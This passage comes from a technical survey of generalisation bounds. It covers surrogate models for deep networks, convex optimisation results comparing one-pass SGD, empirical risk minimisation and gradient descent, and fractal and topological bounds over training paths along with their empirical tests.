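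Bachmann and colleagues attribute the spheres example to an unusual dataset, in which only distance from the centre determines the label, rather than to a deeper problem with neural networks. The experiments support this for the moved points. But removing one bad dataset doesn't prove that a uniform bound is small, since there could be another. The remedy also depends on knowing that distance determines the label, and it doesn't affect the theorem about linear classifiers.

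### Surrogates for deep networks

Extending the interpolator results to deep networks would require a measure of size as precise as length is for linear regression. The usual products of layer norms are much less precise, and Koehler and colleagues leave the problem open. Surrogates are easier to extend because a theorist can look for one after training, for example by compressing the network.

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses the fact that a network's error rate cannot exceed the error rate of a surrogate model plus the rate at which the two disagree. The surrogate can be simple enough to have a tight guarantee of its own, and estimating the disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels. The resulting guarantee covers the original network, whereas many earlier bounds covered only a compressed or randomised version. The method works with almost any surrogate, so it does not require knowing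 the true rule or identifying the memorised noise. However, the guarantee is partly a measurement because it relies on fresh inputs, and it does not explain why training produced a network that a simple model can imitate.

*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) uses randomly chosen networks as the surrogate for the single network whose parameters are their average. Passing from the random networks to the single one adds little to the bound if the difference between the random networks' average loss and the single network's loss is about the same on training data as on new data. The proof limits the amount added with the Rademacher complexity of a class of smooth networks, so uniform convergence has to hold only for the difference between the two losses.

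## Convex problems where the effect of the training method can be proved

Surrogates and low-norm interpolators leave open how much of a model's success comes from the training method itself. Theorists can answer this exactly in stochastic convex optimisation, where the loss on each example is a convex function of the parameters. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, so gradient descent with suitable steps gets as close to the lowest empirical risk as we like. Differences in generalisation between two methods therefore don't come from one of them getting stuck in a worse local minimum.

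In the standard set-up, the model is a vector w of d numbers with length at most 1. Moving w by some distance changes the loss on any example by at most that distance. A method's excess risk is its population risk minus the lowest population risk of any allowed w. The guarantees below must hold for every problem of this kind, so a single artificial problem can refute a guarantee.

### Why one pass of SGD works in any dimension

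Suppose SGD uses each of n training examples once, takes steps of size η = 1/√n from w = 0, and returns the average of the points it passes through. The expected excess risk of this average is at most 1/√n for any number of parameters. With 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.01.

The proof follows the distance to the best model, w\*. Let w_t be the parameters just before SGD uses example z_t, and let g_t be the gradient of the loss there, which has length at most 1. A step changes the squared distance to w\* by at most −2η g_t · (w_t − w\*) + η². The squared distance starts at no more than 1 and can't become negative, so the average of g_t · (w_t − w\*) over the n steps is at most

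1/(2ηn) + η/2 = 1/√n

By convexity, the average of f(w_t, z_t) − f(w\*, z_t) is no larger, where f is the loss. SGD computes w_t before using z_t, so z_t is a fresh example for w_t, and on average f(w_t, z_t) equals the population risk of w_t. The argument does not involve the final model's empirical risk or its generalisation gap.

### Some models that fit perfectly fail

*Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) presents a convex problem in which minimising the empirical risk can fail. Each example is a random list of d zeros and ones, and the loss is the length of the parameter vector w after deleting the coordinates where the example has a 0. The best model is w = 0, which has no loss on any example.

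A given coordinate is marked 0 in all n training examples with probability 2^−n. If d is larger than 2^n, the chance that this happens to at least one coordinate is above 63%. Setting that coordinate to 1 and the rest to 0 gives an empirical risk of 0 but a population risk of 1/2, because half of all fresh examples mark the coordinate 1. Unlike the failure in Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, this one is harmful, because a bad model fits the training data perfectly. One-sided uniform convergence over the unit ball therefore fails as well.

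The construction needs more than a million parameters for 20 examples. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, reduced this to six parameters per example. In d dimensions, one can choose 2^(d/6) directions that are all at least 60 degrees apart. Each example in Feldman's problem contains a random half of these directions. The loss is the larger of 1/2 and the largest inner product between w and any direction in the example.

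With at most d/6 training examples, there is a better-than-even chance that some direction is missing from all of them. Pointing w in that direction gives a loss of 1/2 on every training example, the lowest possible, but a loss of 1 on half of all fresh examples. Its population risk is therefore 3/4, while w = 0 achieves 1/2. With d = 6,000 parameters and 1,000 examples, some minimiser of the empirical risk can thus have an excess risk of 0.25, whereas one pass of SGD guarantees an expected excess risk of at most 0.032. In a version with smooth losses, whose gradients change gradually, a minimiser can still have an excess risk of 1/128 at the same sample size.

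Feldman also proved that uniform convergence to within ε requires on the order of d/ε² examples. *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2023) showed that minimising the empirical risk requires fewer, about d/ε + 1/ε² up to logarithmic factors. For a million parameters and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, uniform convergence needs 10 billion examples, minimising the empirical risk needs 100 million, and one pass of SGD needs 10,000.

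### Reaching only a few points is not enough

In Feldman's problem, w = 0 is also a minimiser, so a sensible training method might avoid the minimisers that generalise badly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ruled this out by adding a small term to the loss that pulls every coordinate towards 1, which leaves the empirical risk with exactly one minimiser. In coordinates that every training example marks 0, nothing in the data counteracts this term, so the minimiser has length 1 and a population risk of at least 1/2. However, this version uses infinitely many dimensions, and models whose empirical risk is very close to the minimum can still generalise.

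Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, closed both gaps. They constructed a problem with 6n parameters in which, with probability at least 1/2, every model whose empirical risk is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum has an excess risk above a fixed constant. Drawing models at random until one fits this well would therefore fail too. In their construction, the loss makes one part of the parameters record which examples are in the training set. A further convex term uses this record to push the other part towards a direction that the training examples do not penalise.

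This problem has only 2n possible examples, and their order doesn't affect the minimiser. A method that finds the exact minimiser therefore has fewer than 7^n possible outputs, which take up no volume in the 6n-dimensional parameter space. Yet at least half of all training sets lead to a bad output. The finite-class formula is consistent with this, since for 7^n models and losses between 0 and 1 it gives a bound of about 0.99 for every n. The set of models that training reaches can therefore fill a negligible part of parameter space and still be too rich to guarantee generalisation.

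Restricting w to a norm ball doesn't solve the problem either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a more general version of their example, in which the loss is the distance from w to an unknown centre, again ignoring the coordinates marked 0. As the data grow, a safe limit on the length of w must shrink to 0 if the centre is at 0, but must approach 1 if the centre has length 1, so no limit chosen without knowing the source works for both.

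### Stability without uniform convergence

Penalising the length of w works in cases where limiting it fails. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add (λ/2)·‖w‖² to the empirical risk, which makes its graph curve upwards in every direction. Replacing one training example then moves the minimiser by at most about 4/(λn), so its loss on any example changes by at most the same amount. The expected excess risk is at most about 4/(λn) + λ/2, where λ/2 allows for the error that the penalty introduces. With n = 10,000 and λ = 0.03, the bound is about 0.03.

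This argument uses only stability. The penalty works by limiting how much one example can influence the result. Uniform convergence still fails for the penalised loss, even over models close to the best one.

Hardt, Recht and Singer applied the same idea to gradient methods in 2016. They compared two runs of gradient descent on training sets that differ in one example. If the loss is convex and smooth and the step size η is not too large, a step on the examples the sets share never moves the two runs further apart. Only the differing example can separate them, and it contributes 1/n of the average loss, so each step adds at most 2η/n to the distance. After T steps the distance is at most 2ηT/n, and so is the difference in loss on any example.

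If the loss is not smooth, a gradient step can increase the distance between the two runs. *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (Amir, Koren and Livni, 2021) describes a construction by Bassily and colleagues in which this happens. Nearly every training example has a loss equal to the largest coordinate of w, or 0 if no coordinate is positive. A rare kind of training example slightly increases every coordinate. Gradient descent stays at 0 unless the training set contains one of these rare examples. If it does, the first step makes every coordinate slightly positive, and each later step lowers a different coordinate by the step size η. These later steps are perpendicular, so after T of them the two runs are about η√T apart.

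Bassily and colleagues proved in 2020 that this is essentially the worst case. Up to constants, the expected excess risk of full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, is at most

η√T + 1/(ηT) + ηT/n

The middle term is the error from stopping before the minimum, and the other two come from instability. The table gives their values for n = 10,000, without the constants.

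| Step size η | Steps T | η√T | 1/(ηT) | ηT/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.000001 | 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The settings in the top row are the usual ones for minimising the empirical risk. They are safe for smooth losses, where the η√T term disappears, but the guarantee is vacuous for non-smooth losses. Matching the accuracy of one pass of SGD takes 100 million tiny steps, each using all 10,000 examples.

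These bounds concern the average over training sets. Bounds that hold with high probability used to have an extra factor of ln n, which *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) removed. For a β-stable method with losses between 0 and 1, the gap is at most of order β·ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) showed that no better bound follows from uniform stability alone.

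### Gradient descent and a second pass can overfit

An unstable method can still generalise well. In Bassily and colleagues' example, every point that gradient descent reaches does well on new data. Amir, Koren and Livni turned the instability into overfitting by combining this example with the random lists of zeros and ones. In their problem, the faint push affects only the coordinates that every training example marks 0. Gradient descent then pushes these coordinates down one at a time, and no training loss counteracts this. A new example marks about half of them 1, so its loss is about η√(T/2).

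They proved that the excess risk can be at least of order η√T + 1/(ηT), capped at a constant. For T = n steps of size 1/√n, it can be at least 1/48 however large n is. Even with the best step size, which is about T^(−3/4), gradient descent needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps to guarantee an excess risk of ε, while SGD needs 1/ε². Adding a squared-length penalty to the empirical risk doesn't reduce the number of steps gradient descent needs, at least with the standard step sizes they analysed. The penalised minimiser is stable, but gradient descent has to get very close to it to benefit.

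Their construction requires more than 2^n parameters, so it remained possible that gradient descent rarely overfits in realistic dimensions. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, Sherman and Koren, 2024) gets the same rate with about 180n² parameters when T = n, using losses that are differentiable everywhere. Gradient descent with the usual settings therefore needs at least order √d examples. Livni later reduced the number of parameters to order n.

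Gradient descent with tiny steps can also generalise poorly if it trains for long enough. Burla and Livni proved that its excess risk can be at least of order √(ηT/n^1.5) once ηT exceeds √n. With 10,000 examples, this expression equals 0.1 at ηT = 10,000, and the lower bound reaches its constant limit at ηT = 1,000,000. The upper bound of Bassily and colleagues is already vacuous at ηT = 10,000, so the exact effect of long training on excess risk remains unknown.

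SGD can lose its guarantee of low excess risk as soon as it reuses the data. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) shows that, with n examples and steps of size 1/√n, the excess risk is at most of order 1/√n after one pass but can be as large as a constant by the end of the second. With step size η and T steps in total, the excess risk from the second pass on can be of order η√T + 1/(ηT), as for full-batch gradient descent. This result holds with probability 1/2, for any order of the examples, in a problem with about 512n parameters. If SGD instead draws examples at random with replacement, the same rate applies after about n·ln n steps, when it has probably seen them all.

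During the first pass in their construction, the parameters stay almost at the starting point, but tiny changes in them encode the training examples. Once all the examples are encoded, these changes determine a direction that no training example penalises, and the later steps follow it. SGD can't follow this direction earlier because it depends on examples that SGD has not yet used.

The effect may be small in practice. For 34 passes or more, the proof guarantees an excess of only about 0.00004, which is more than 1/√n only with over 570 million examples. The true excess may be larger. The result also requires non-smooth losses. Neural networks often train for many passes and still generalise, so these theorems don't predict what happens to them. But they do show that gradient steps on a well-behaved loss aren't enough to explain generalisation.

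### A ball centred on a path that the data source determines

Restricting the set of models works much better in generalised linear problems, where the loss depends on w only through a weighted sum of the inputs, as in logistic regression. Uniform convergence then holds over any ball whose centre is fixed before the data arrive. If the ball has radius K and the inputs have length at most 1, the expected largest one-sided gap is at most 2K/√n, regardless of the centre or the number of parameters.

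*Thinking Outside the Ball* (Amir, Livni and Srebro, 2022) used this to analyse gradient descent with no penalty or limit on the length of w. Gradient descent can bring the empirical risk within about ε of the best model of length 1 by taking 1/ε² steps of size ε. For ε = 0.01, these 10,000 steps could move w a distance of 100, so an ordinary norm ball, centred on the starting point, would need a radius of 100. It would then take 400 million examples to bring the bound 200/√n down to 0.01.

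A better centre is the point that gradient descent would reach if it could use the population risk instead of the empirical risk. Nobody can compute this point without knowing the data source, but it does not depend on the training set, so a proof can use it. Amir, Livni and Srebro proved that, with high probability, the actual run stays within a distance of order

ηt/√n + η√t

of a path fixed by the data source after t steps, up to a logarithmic factor. With 10,000 steps of size 0.01 and 10,000 examples, both terms equal 1. If the radius were exactly 1, the bound 2/√n would reach 0.01 at 40,000 examples, a ten-thousandth of the number for the ordinary ball.

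In general, bounds over the ordinary ball require about 1/ε⁴ examples, while bounds over the centred ball require about 1/ε², which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. The number of steps is also about 1/ε², compared with the 1/ε⁴ that gradient descent needs on general convex problems. Uniform convergence gives a better guarantee here than stability because it allows larger steps.

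This is the clearest case where covering a region that training reaches explains why a training method works. The proof describes the region without assuming that the parameter settings in it generalise. But the distance bound applies to every standard convex problem, including those where gradient descent overfits. Staying near a fixed path helps here only because generalised linear losses also satisfy uniform convergence over balls.

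Gradient descent may move far from its starting point in a generalised linear problem, but runs on different training sets end up close together. In Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST experiments, by contrast, such runs ended up further apart as the training sets grew.

### Low population risk with a large gap

Even when a method works, its generalisation gap can be large. Koren and colleagues showed in 2022 that one pass of SGD can find a solution with nearly the lowest possible population risk but an empirical risk far above the minimum. They called this benign underfitting. Their construction needed a number of parameters exponential in the sample size n. Schliserman and colleagues reduced this to about n², and Vansover-Hager and colleagues to about n·ln n.

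In the version by Vansover-Hager and colleagues, each direction appears in a fresh example with a probability of only about 1/n², but there are so many directions that one probably appears in all of the first n/16 training examples and in none of the others. The parameters hardly move during those first examples. They then move in that direction, which the loss on the remaining examples does not penalise. The final model has a high loss on a sixteenth of its training set and a low loss on nearly all new data.

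With steps of size 1/√n, the model's empirical risk exceeds its population risk by a constant, so any two-sided bound on the gap between them must be at least that constant. A one-sided bound can be small, but it shows only that the population risk is not far above the empirical risk, which is itself high. We therefore can't prove that SGD does well here by taking the empirical risk and adding a bound on the gap, whichever set of models the bound covers. The proof at the start of this section avoids the problem by evaluating each w_t on the next example, before SGD uses it.

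Amir, Livni and Srebro report a result by Dauber and colleagues that is a further obstacle to explaining SGD's generalisation by the set of parameters it reaches. For some convex problems, SGD's outputs do not stay within any small set of near-minimisers of the empirical risk, even when the set can depend on the data source. A set is small here if minimising the empirical risk over it would generalise well.

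### How much the model reveals about its training set

Information-theoretic bounds also apply to the trained model, but they measure its dependence on the data by mutual information rather than stability. The mutual information I is the average amount of information that the learned parameters contain about the training set. For losses between 0 and 1 and n training examples, the expected gap is at most √(I/(2n)), with I in natural units. If the parameters contain one bit per training example, or 0.69 natural units, the bound is about 0.59 however large n is.

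The convex constructions above show why this is a problem, since their parameters can record the whole training set. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Haghifam and colleagues (2023), among others, on this limitation. On some convex problems, representative bounds of this kind stay above a positive constant for gradient descent, even with settings for which a stability analysis proves that the excess risk goes to zero.

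Peng and colleagues got around this by applying the information bound to a nearby training path and adding the difference in loss between the two paths. The nearby path is used only in the proof, so it may depend on the training data and on every random choice made in training. The trained model may reveal a lot about its training set, but it is close to a model that reveals little. As with the surrogates of Negrea and colleagues, the proof ignores details of the trained model that hardly affect its predictions on new data. The resulting bound for gradient descent on these problems falls as 1/√n.

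## Bounds over the points visited on the actual training set

The bound of Peng and colleagues covers only the final model. Other bounds cover the visited set, which is every model along the path of training on the actual data. These bounds avoid the counterexamples to uniform convergence over the reached set, because the visited set contains no models trained on other data. But they need a correction for the path's dependence on the training set, and nobody can compute it for SGD or Adam, a popular variant of SGD that adjusts each parameter's step size separately.

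### Few points, but the data choose them

In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the two-sided bound over the reached set is nearly 1 because the classifier trained on one dataset is tested on the negated version of that dataset. In a bound over the visited set, the classifiers from a run are tested only on the data from that run. A tenth of the way through the run, the classifier is wrong on about 10% of fresh examples but right on every example it has already used, so its training error is about 9% and its gap is about 0.01. For large training sets, the gap is never much larger than this during the run.

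The number of points on a path has very little effect on the bound. Suppose someone fixes 10,000 checkpoints (saved parameter settings) before seeing any data and tests them on n = 50,000 examples. With a failure probability of 0.01, the finite-class formula limits the largest gap to √((ln 10,000 + ln 100)/100,000), or about 0.012. For a million checkpoints, the bound rises only to about 0.014.

The formula doesn't apply to a real run because the training data influence every checkpoint after the starting point. This is the same problem that arose with the coin-flipping models.

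A valid bound on the largest gap along the whole path would be useful in practice because it would hold wherever training stops. People often decide when to stop by looking at the results so far, and Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* that the usual bounds for the last step don't allow this.

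### The cost of dependence

Comparing two experiments shows what the correction looks like. In the real one, we train on a dataset and measure the gaps of N checkpoints on the same dataset. In the imaginary one, we measure the gaps on a second dataset from the same source. The checkpoints are independent of the second dataset, so the probability that any of them has a gap of at least ε on it is at most N·exp(−2nε²).

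The total mutual information, I∞, is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any event can be more probable in the real experiment than in the imaginary one. It is a worst-case version of ordinary mutual information. In the real experiment, the probability of a gap of at least ε is therefore at most N·exp(I∞)·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a failure probability ζ gives

largest gap ≤ √( (ln N + I∞ + ln(1/ζ)) / (2n) )

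Leroux and colleagues show that almost all the bounds in this literature share this form, apart from constants:

√( (complexity of the path + dependence on the data + ln(1/ζ)) / n )

The dependence term prevents anyone from artificially tightening the bound by shrinking the set to a single model after seeing the data. If a search keeps only the best-fitting of 1,024 coin-flipping models, the set has N = 1, but its I∞ is ln 1,024, so the bound is the same as the union bound over all 1,024 models.

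The term can also be far too large. In the linear example, each training step adds one example's input, multiplied by its label, to the weights, so anyone who saw the path could work out the training set, except for the signs. The path always matches the training set in the real experiment but almost never matches the second dataset in the imaginary one. I∞ is therefore infinite and the bound is vacuous, although the largest gap on the path is about 0.01.

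Covering the whole path doesn't give a tighter bound of this form for the final model. The path includes the final model, so it reveals at least as much about the training data, and a bound for a single model has no complexity term. The reasons to study the path are that a bound over it holds wherever training stops, and that the path's shape near a minimum may indicate how good that minimum is.

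### Fractal dimension

Early bounds measured the complexity of a path by its fractal dimension. If the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the path grows like (1/r)^s as r shrinks, the path has dimension s. A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled square has dimension 2. Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement, traces a path so jagged that its dimension is 2 in any space with at least two dimensions. The logarithm of the number of balls is about s·ln(1/r), so s replaces the number of parameters in a covering bound.

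Şimşekli, Sener and colleagues (2020), in *Hausdorff Dimension, Heavy Tails, and Generalization in Neural Networks*, modelled SGD as a continuous-time random process whose noise can be heavy-tailed, so that very large jumps are far more common than under a Gaussian distribution. The tail index α, between 0 and 2, measures how heavy the tails are. It is 2 for Gaussian noise and smaller for heavier tails. In the simplest version of the process, the dimension of the path equals α. Heavier tails lower the dimension because the path forms tight clusters joined by long jumps, and a few small balls can cover each cluster. The theory therefore predicts that heavier tails give smaller generalisation gaps.

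One of their theorems has no dependence term, because it covers the paths for all possible training sets together. It assumes there are only countably many possible examples. Combining countably many paths doesn't raise the Hausdorff dimension, a more technical version of fractal dimension, but it can greatly increase the number of balls needed to cover them. For example, the rational numbers between 0 and 1 are countable and have Hausdorff dimension 0, but covering them takes as many balls as covering the whole interval. The theorem rules out this problem by assuming the combined set is regular. Since the combined set contains the reached set and the bound is two-sided, Nagarajan and Kolter's examples must break one of the assumptions or have too few training examples for the theorem to apply.

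Another theorem covers a single path. For losses between 0 and 1 and a large enough n, the gap along the path is, with probability at least 1 − γ, at most

2√( ((s + 1)·ln²(nL²) + ln(7M/γ)) / n )

Here s is the dimension of the path and L limits how fast the loss changes as the parameters move. M limits how much more probable an event can be than if the path and the data were independent, so ln M plays the role of I∞. With s = 2, L = 1, n = 50,000, γ = 0.01 and no dependence (M = 1), the formula gives about 0.17 for any number of parameters. But the result exceeds 1 once ln M passes about 12,000, which is only a third of a bit per training example. Şimşekli and colleagues concede that the condition on M is hard to verify, and they had to correct the theorem and its proof after publication.

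Two later papers made the dimension easier to estimate and to justify. Birdal and colleagues (2021) estimated it from the minimum spanning tree of a sample of checkpoints, which is the shortest network of straight links that connects them all. If the total length of the tree grows as the square root of the number of checkpoints, for instance, the dimension is 2. Researchers call the dimension measured this way the persistent homology dimension, after the branch of topology it comes from.

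Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Şimşekli (2023) changed the definition of distance. They measured how far apart two parameter settings are by the average difference between their losses on the training examples:

ρ(w, w′) = (1/n) Σ |ℓ(w, z_i) − ℓ(w′, z_i)|

Swapping two hidden units no longer counts as a move. The bound also no longer requires a limit L on how fast the loss can change. However, its dependence term is more complicated. Simplifying that term requires an extra stability assumption, and the resulting bound falls only as n^(−1/3).

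### A preference over whole paths

Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues removed that assumption by applying PAC-Bayes theory to paths. Their bound charges for departing from a preference over whole sets of models, instead of over single models. For losses between 0 and 1, the main inequality says that with probability at least 1 − ζ,

E[largest gap on the path] ≤ 2·E[Rad(path)] + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/ζ) )/λ + 9λ/(8n)

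Q is the distribution of paths that training produces on the actual training set, and both expectations are averages over paths drawn from Q. P is a distribution over paths and λ is a positive number, both fixed in advance. KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q departs from P. Rad is the Rademacher complexity, computed only for the points on the path. With the best λ, the last two terms add up to 3√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/ζ))/(2n) ), so the bound again has the form of the template.

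The proof starts with paths drawn from P, which don't depend on the data, so ordinary uniform convergence applies to each of them. A standard inequality then extends the result to Q, but loosens the bound by an amount that depends on KL(Q‖P). The same argument yields bounds for both kinds of fractal dimension, with smaller dependence terms than before. It also improves the rate for the loss-based dimension from n^(−1/3) to n^(−1/2). With 50,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the rate falls from 0.027 to 0.0045.

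For some methods the dependence term has a usable limit. Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at every step, and the noise partly hides the influence of the data. If step k has size η_k and gradient g_k, the expected largest gap over T steps is at most of order

√( (1/(nσ²)) Σ η_k ‖g_k‖² )

where σ² sets the strength of the noise. The path reveals most about the data when the gradients are large compared with the noise. Covering the whole path has a cost here. In continuous time, a 2018 bound by Mou and colleagues on the expected gap of the final model falls as 1/n, while the corresponding bound for the whole path falls as 1/√n and holds with high probability.

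Ordinary SGD adds no such noise, so several researchers have added it only in the analysis. Neu and colleagues (2021) added Gaussian noise to the output of SGD to bound the final model's generalisation gap, and Peng and colleagues' use of a nearby path is a similar technique. Nobody has yet extended this technique to the largest gap over a whole path. Leroux and colleagues report that no usable bound on the dependence term is known for SGD or Adam as used in practice.

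### Measures for a finite list of checkpoints

Fractal dimension is also a poor fit for real training, because a computer visits finitely many points and any finite set has dimension 0. The number of balls needed to cover it stops growing once each point has its own ball. The theorems therefore concern an idealised continuous process, while the experiments estimate a dimension from the checkpoints of a real run. *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues, 2024) closed this gap by proving bounds in terms of quantities that are meaningful for a finite list of points.

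One of these is the length of the minimum spanning tree itself. Let E be this length for the checkpoints recorded after training has nearly converged. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − ζ, the largest gap among them is at most

2√( 2·ln(1 + 4L√n·E)/n ) + 2/√n + 3√( (I∞ + ln(1/ζ))/(2n) )

Checkpoints that lie close together need only short links, so they add little to E.

The other quantity is magnitude, which measures the effective number of distinct points at a chosen scale t. Two checkpoints at distance r have a magnitude of 2/(1 + e^(−tr)), which is 1 when they coincide and approaches 2 as they move apart. With more checkpoints, each gets a weight that is small if it has many close neighbours, and the magnitude is the sum of the weights. Some weights can be negative, so Andreeva and colleagues sum only the positive ones and call the result positive magnitude.

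Both quantities can be calculated from saved checkpoints of SGD or Adam, but they can't improve the bound much. With 5,000 checkpoints, n = 50,000, L = 1 and every link in the tree of length 0.1, E is about 500 and the first term of the bound is 0.046. Doubling the length of the tree raises that term by only 0.001. Counting the checkpoints instead, with 2√(2·ln 5,000/n), gives 0.037. So no measure of the path's shape can lower the bound by more than 0.037, while the dependence term alone exceeds 1 if I∞ is above about 11,000.

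### Stability in place of the dependence term

Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, replaced the dependence term with a form of stability that applies to a whole path. Suppose we replace J of the n training examples and train again with the same random choices. The method is β-stable if, however we choose a point on the original path, even by looking at the data, the new path contains a point whose loss on any example differs from the chosen point's by at most βJ, on average over the random choices.

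The new path is independent of the J examples that we removed, so they can serve as fresh test data for it. Stability then carries the result back to the original path. For N checkpoints and losses between 0 and 1, the expected largest gap is at most

2√( 2·ln N / J ) + 2Jβ

A larger J provides more test data but changes the path more. The best J is of order β^(−2/3), which makes the bound of order β^(1/3). If β is 1/n, the bound falls only as n^(−1/3). For 10,000 checkpoints, n = 50,000 and β = 1/n, the best J is about 2,500 and the bound is 0.27, compared with 0.012 for checkpoints fixed in advance.

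A stability of 1/n for the whole path is optimistic. Tuci, Bastian and colleagues prove that β is at most L times the sum of the stability constants of the individual steps. For gradient descent on smooth convex losses, the constant after k steps of size η is 2ηk/n, and these sum to about ηT²/n over T steps. With 10,000 steps of size 0.01, 50,000 examples and L = 1, the sum is 20, so this way of proving stability gives a vacuous bound for a run of ordinary length.

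They therefore estimated β by experiment. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and GraphSAGE, a network for graph data, on MNIST digits converted to graphs. They trained each converged model for 500 more steps of Adam on data it had not seen. They then replaced 50 training examples, repeated the run, and recorded how much the losses on 500 held-out examples changed. The table shows their results for the error rate with a batch size of 64.

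| Model | Learning rate | Estimated β | Largest measured gap | Estimated bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | higher | 0.00047 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Vision transformer | lower | 0.00022 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| GraphSAGE | higher | 0.00026 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| GraphSAGE | lower | 0.00006 | 0.05 | 0.48 |

Batches of 128 gave bounds within 0.01 of these. Six of the eight estimates were therefore below 1, and those six were 10 to 15 times the measured gap. For each model, the lower learning rate gave a smaller bound and a smaller gap.

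These figures are not guarantees, because the definition of β requires the largest change in loss over all possible examples, and 500 held-out examples can only underestimate it, as Tuci, Bastian and colleagues acknowledge. The bounds also cover only the 500 steps of fine-tuning, not the original training. They use the number of steps as the measure of complexity, so tree length and magnitude did not help make them non-vacuous. This evidence does not fully support Leroux and colleagues' claim that covering the visited set restores non-vacuous guarantees.

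### A bound that nearly matches the measured gap

*Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports much tighter bounds. On ImageNet, the bound on the gap between test loss and training loss was 0.33 for an 18-layer residual network, where the largest measured gap was 0.25. For a small vision transformer, the bound was 0.6 and the gap was 0.5. The bound was also close to the gap on CIFAR-10 with the full training set.

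They treat SGD as a process driven by fractional Brownian motion, whose successive movements can be correlated, and calculate the dimension of its path from those correlations. For m training examples, the main term of their bound is

(12·D/m)·√(2s)·( b^(−1/2) + b^(1/2) ), with b = ln( c·L·√m / D )

D is the largest distance between the lists of training losses of any two models in the set, s is the dimension, and c is a constant from the proof.

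Like Şimşekli and colleagues' theorem without a dependence term, this theorem covers all possible training sets together and requires the same regularity assumption. Tan, Zhang and colleagues calculate the numbers from a single run. They estimate D from the change in the training losses between the start and end of the run, and L from the gradients along it. They assume that other training sets would give the same dimension, and they leave out c, which they describe as an artefact of the proof.

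Dropping c is the most serious problem. In the proof, c includes the number of balls needed to cover the combined set at coarse scales. That number could be enormous when the set contains the paths from every possible training set, and a covering bound grows with the number's logarithm. The theorem also assumes losses between 0 and 1, but the usual classification loss is about 6.9 for a network that guesses at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The figures are therefore estimates that happened to lie above the gap.

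Random labels would be a good test of these estimates. A network that fits random labels on CIFAR-10 has an expected test loss of at least ln 10, or 2.3, and a training loss near zero, so its generalisation gap is about 2.3 or more. The network starts and ends with roughly the same training losses as one trained on the true labels, which leaves D and m almost unchanged, and L affects the estimate only through a logarithm. The estimate could therefore grow as much as the gap only if the dimension became several times larger. In the paper's tests of a small residual network on correctly labelled images, the dimension stayed between 2.7 and 3.1. The paper reports no experiment with random labels.

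### Whether the measures predict the gap

Since nobody can compute the full bounds, most experiments test whether the complexity term alone rises and falls with the measured generalisation gap. Şimşekli and colleagues trained VGG networks, a family of convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10 with 4 to 19 layers and 1.3 to 20 million parameters. They estimated the tail index from the last pass through the data and found it strongly correlated with the gap. The four-layer network had the fewest parameters but the highest estimated dimension and the largest gap. Some estimates were above 2, which is impossible for a tail index, and Şimşekli and colleagues attribute these to the estimator. Andreeva and colleagues found that tree length and magnitude tracked the gap better than the persistent homology dimension did, across several vision transformers and graph networks.

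The networks in such experiments usually differ in learning rate and batch size, which can affect both the generalisation gap and the shape of the path. For example, a larger learning rate spaces the checkpoints further apart. Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues repeated the 2023 experiments of Dupuis, Deligiannidis and Şimşekli to see how much this mattered, in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024). They trained fully connected networks on California house prices and on MNIST, and the convolutional network AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with 36 combinations of learning rate and batch size. After convergence they ran another 5,000 steps of SGD and estimated the persistent homology dimension of this stretch of the path, using both ordinary and loss-based distances.

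The table gives the Kendall coefficient between each quantity and the gap. The coefficient is 1 if the network with the higher value always has the larger gap, and −1 if it always has the smaller gap.

| Data and network | Dimension, ordinary distance | Dimension, loss-based | Length of final parameter vector | Learning rate ÷ batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, 5 layers | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
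| House prices, 7 layers | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.81 | −0.84 |
| MNIST, 7 layers | 0.61 | 0.71 | −0.88 | −0.90 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 0.69 | −0.14 | −0.91 | −0.91 |

The dimensions were usually correlated with the gap in the predicted direction, but the length of the parameter vector was more strongly correlated with it in every case. The sign of that stronger correlation differed between datasets. On the two image datasets, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which is known before training starts, was also more strongly correlated with the gap than the dimensions were. The negative coefficient for AlexNet contradicts the earlier experiments, and Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues could not explain the difference.

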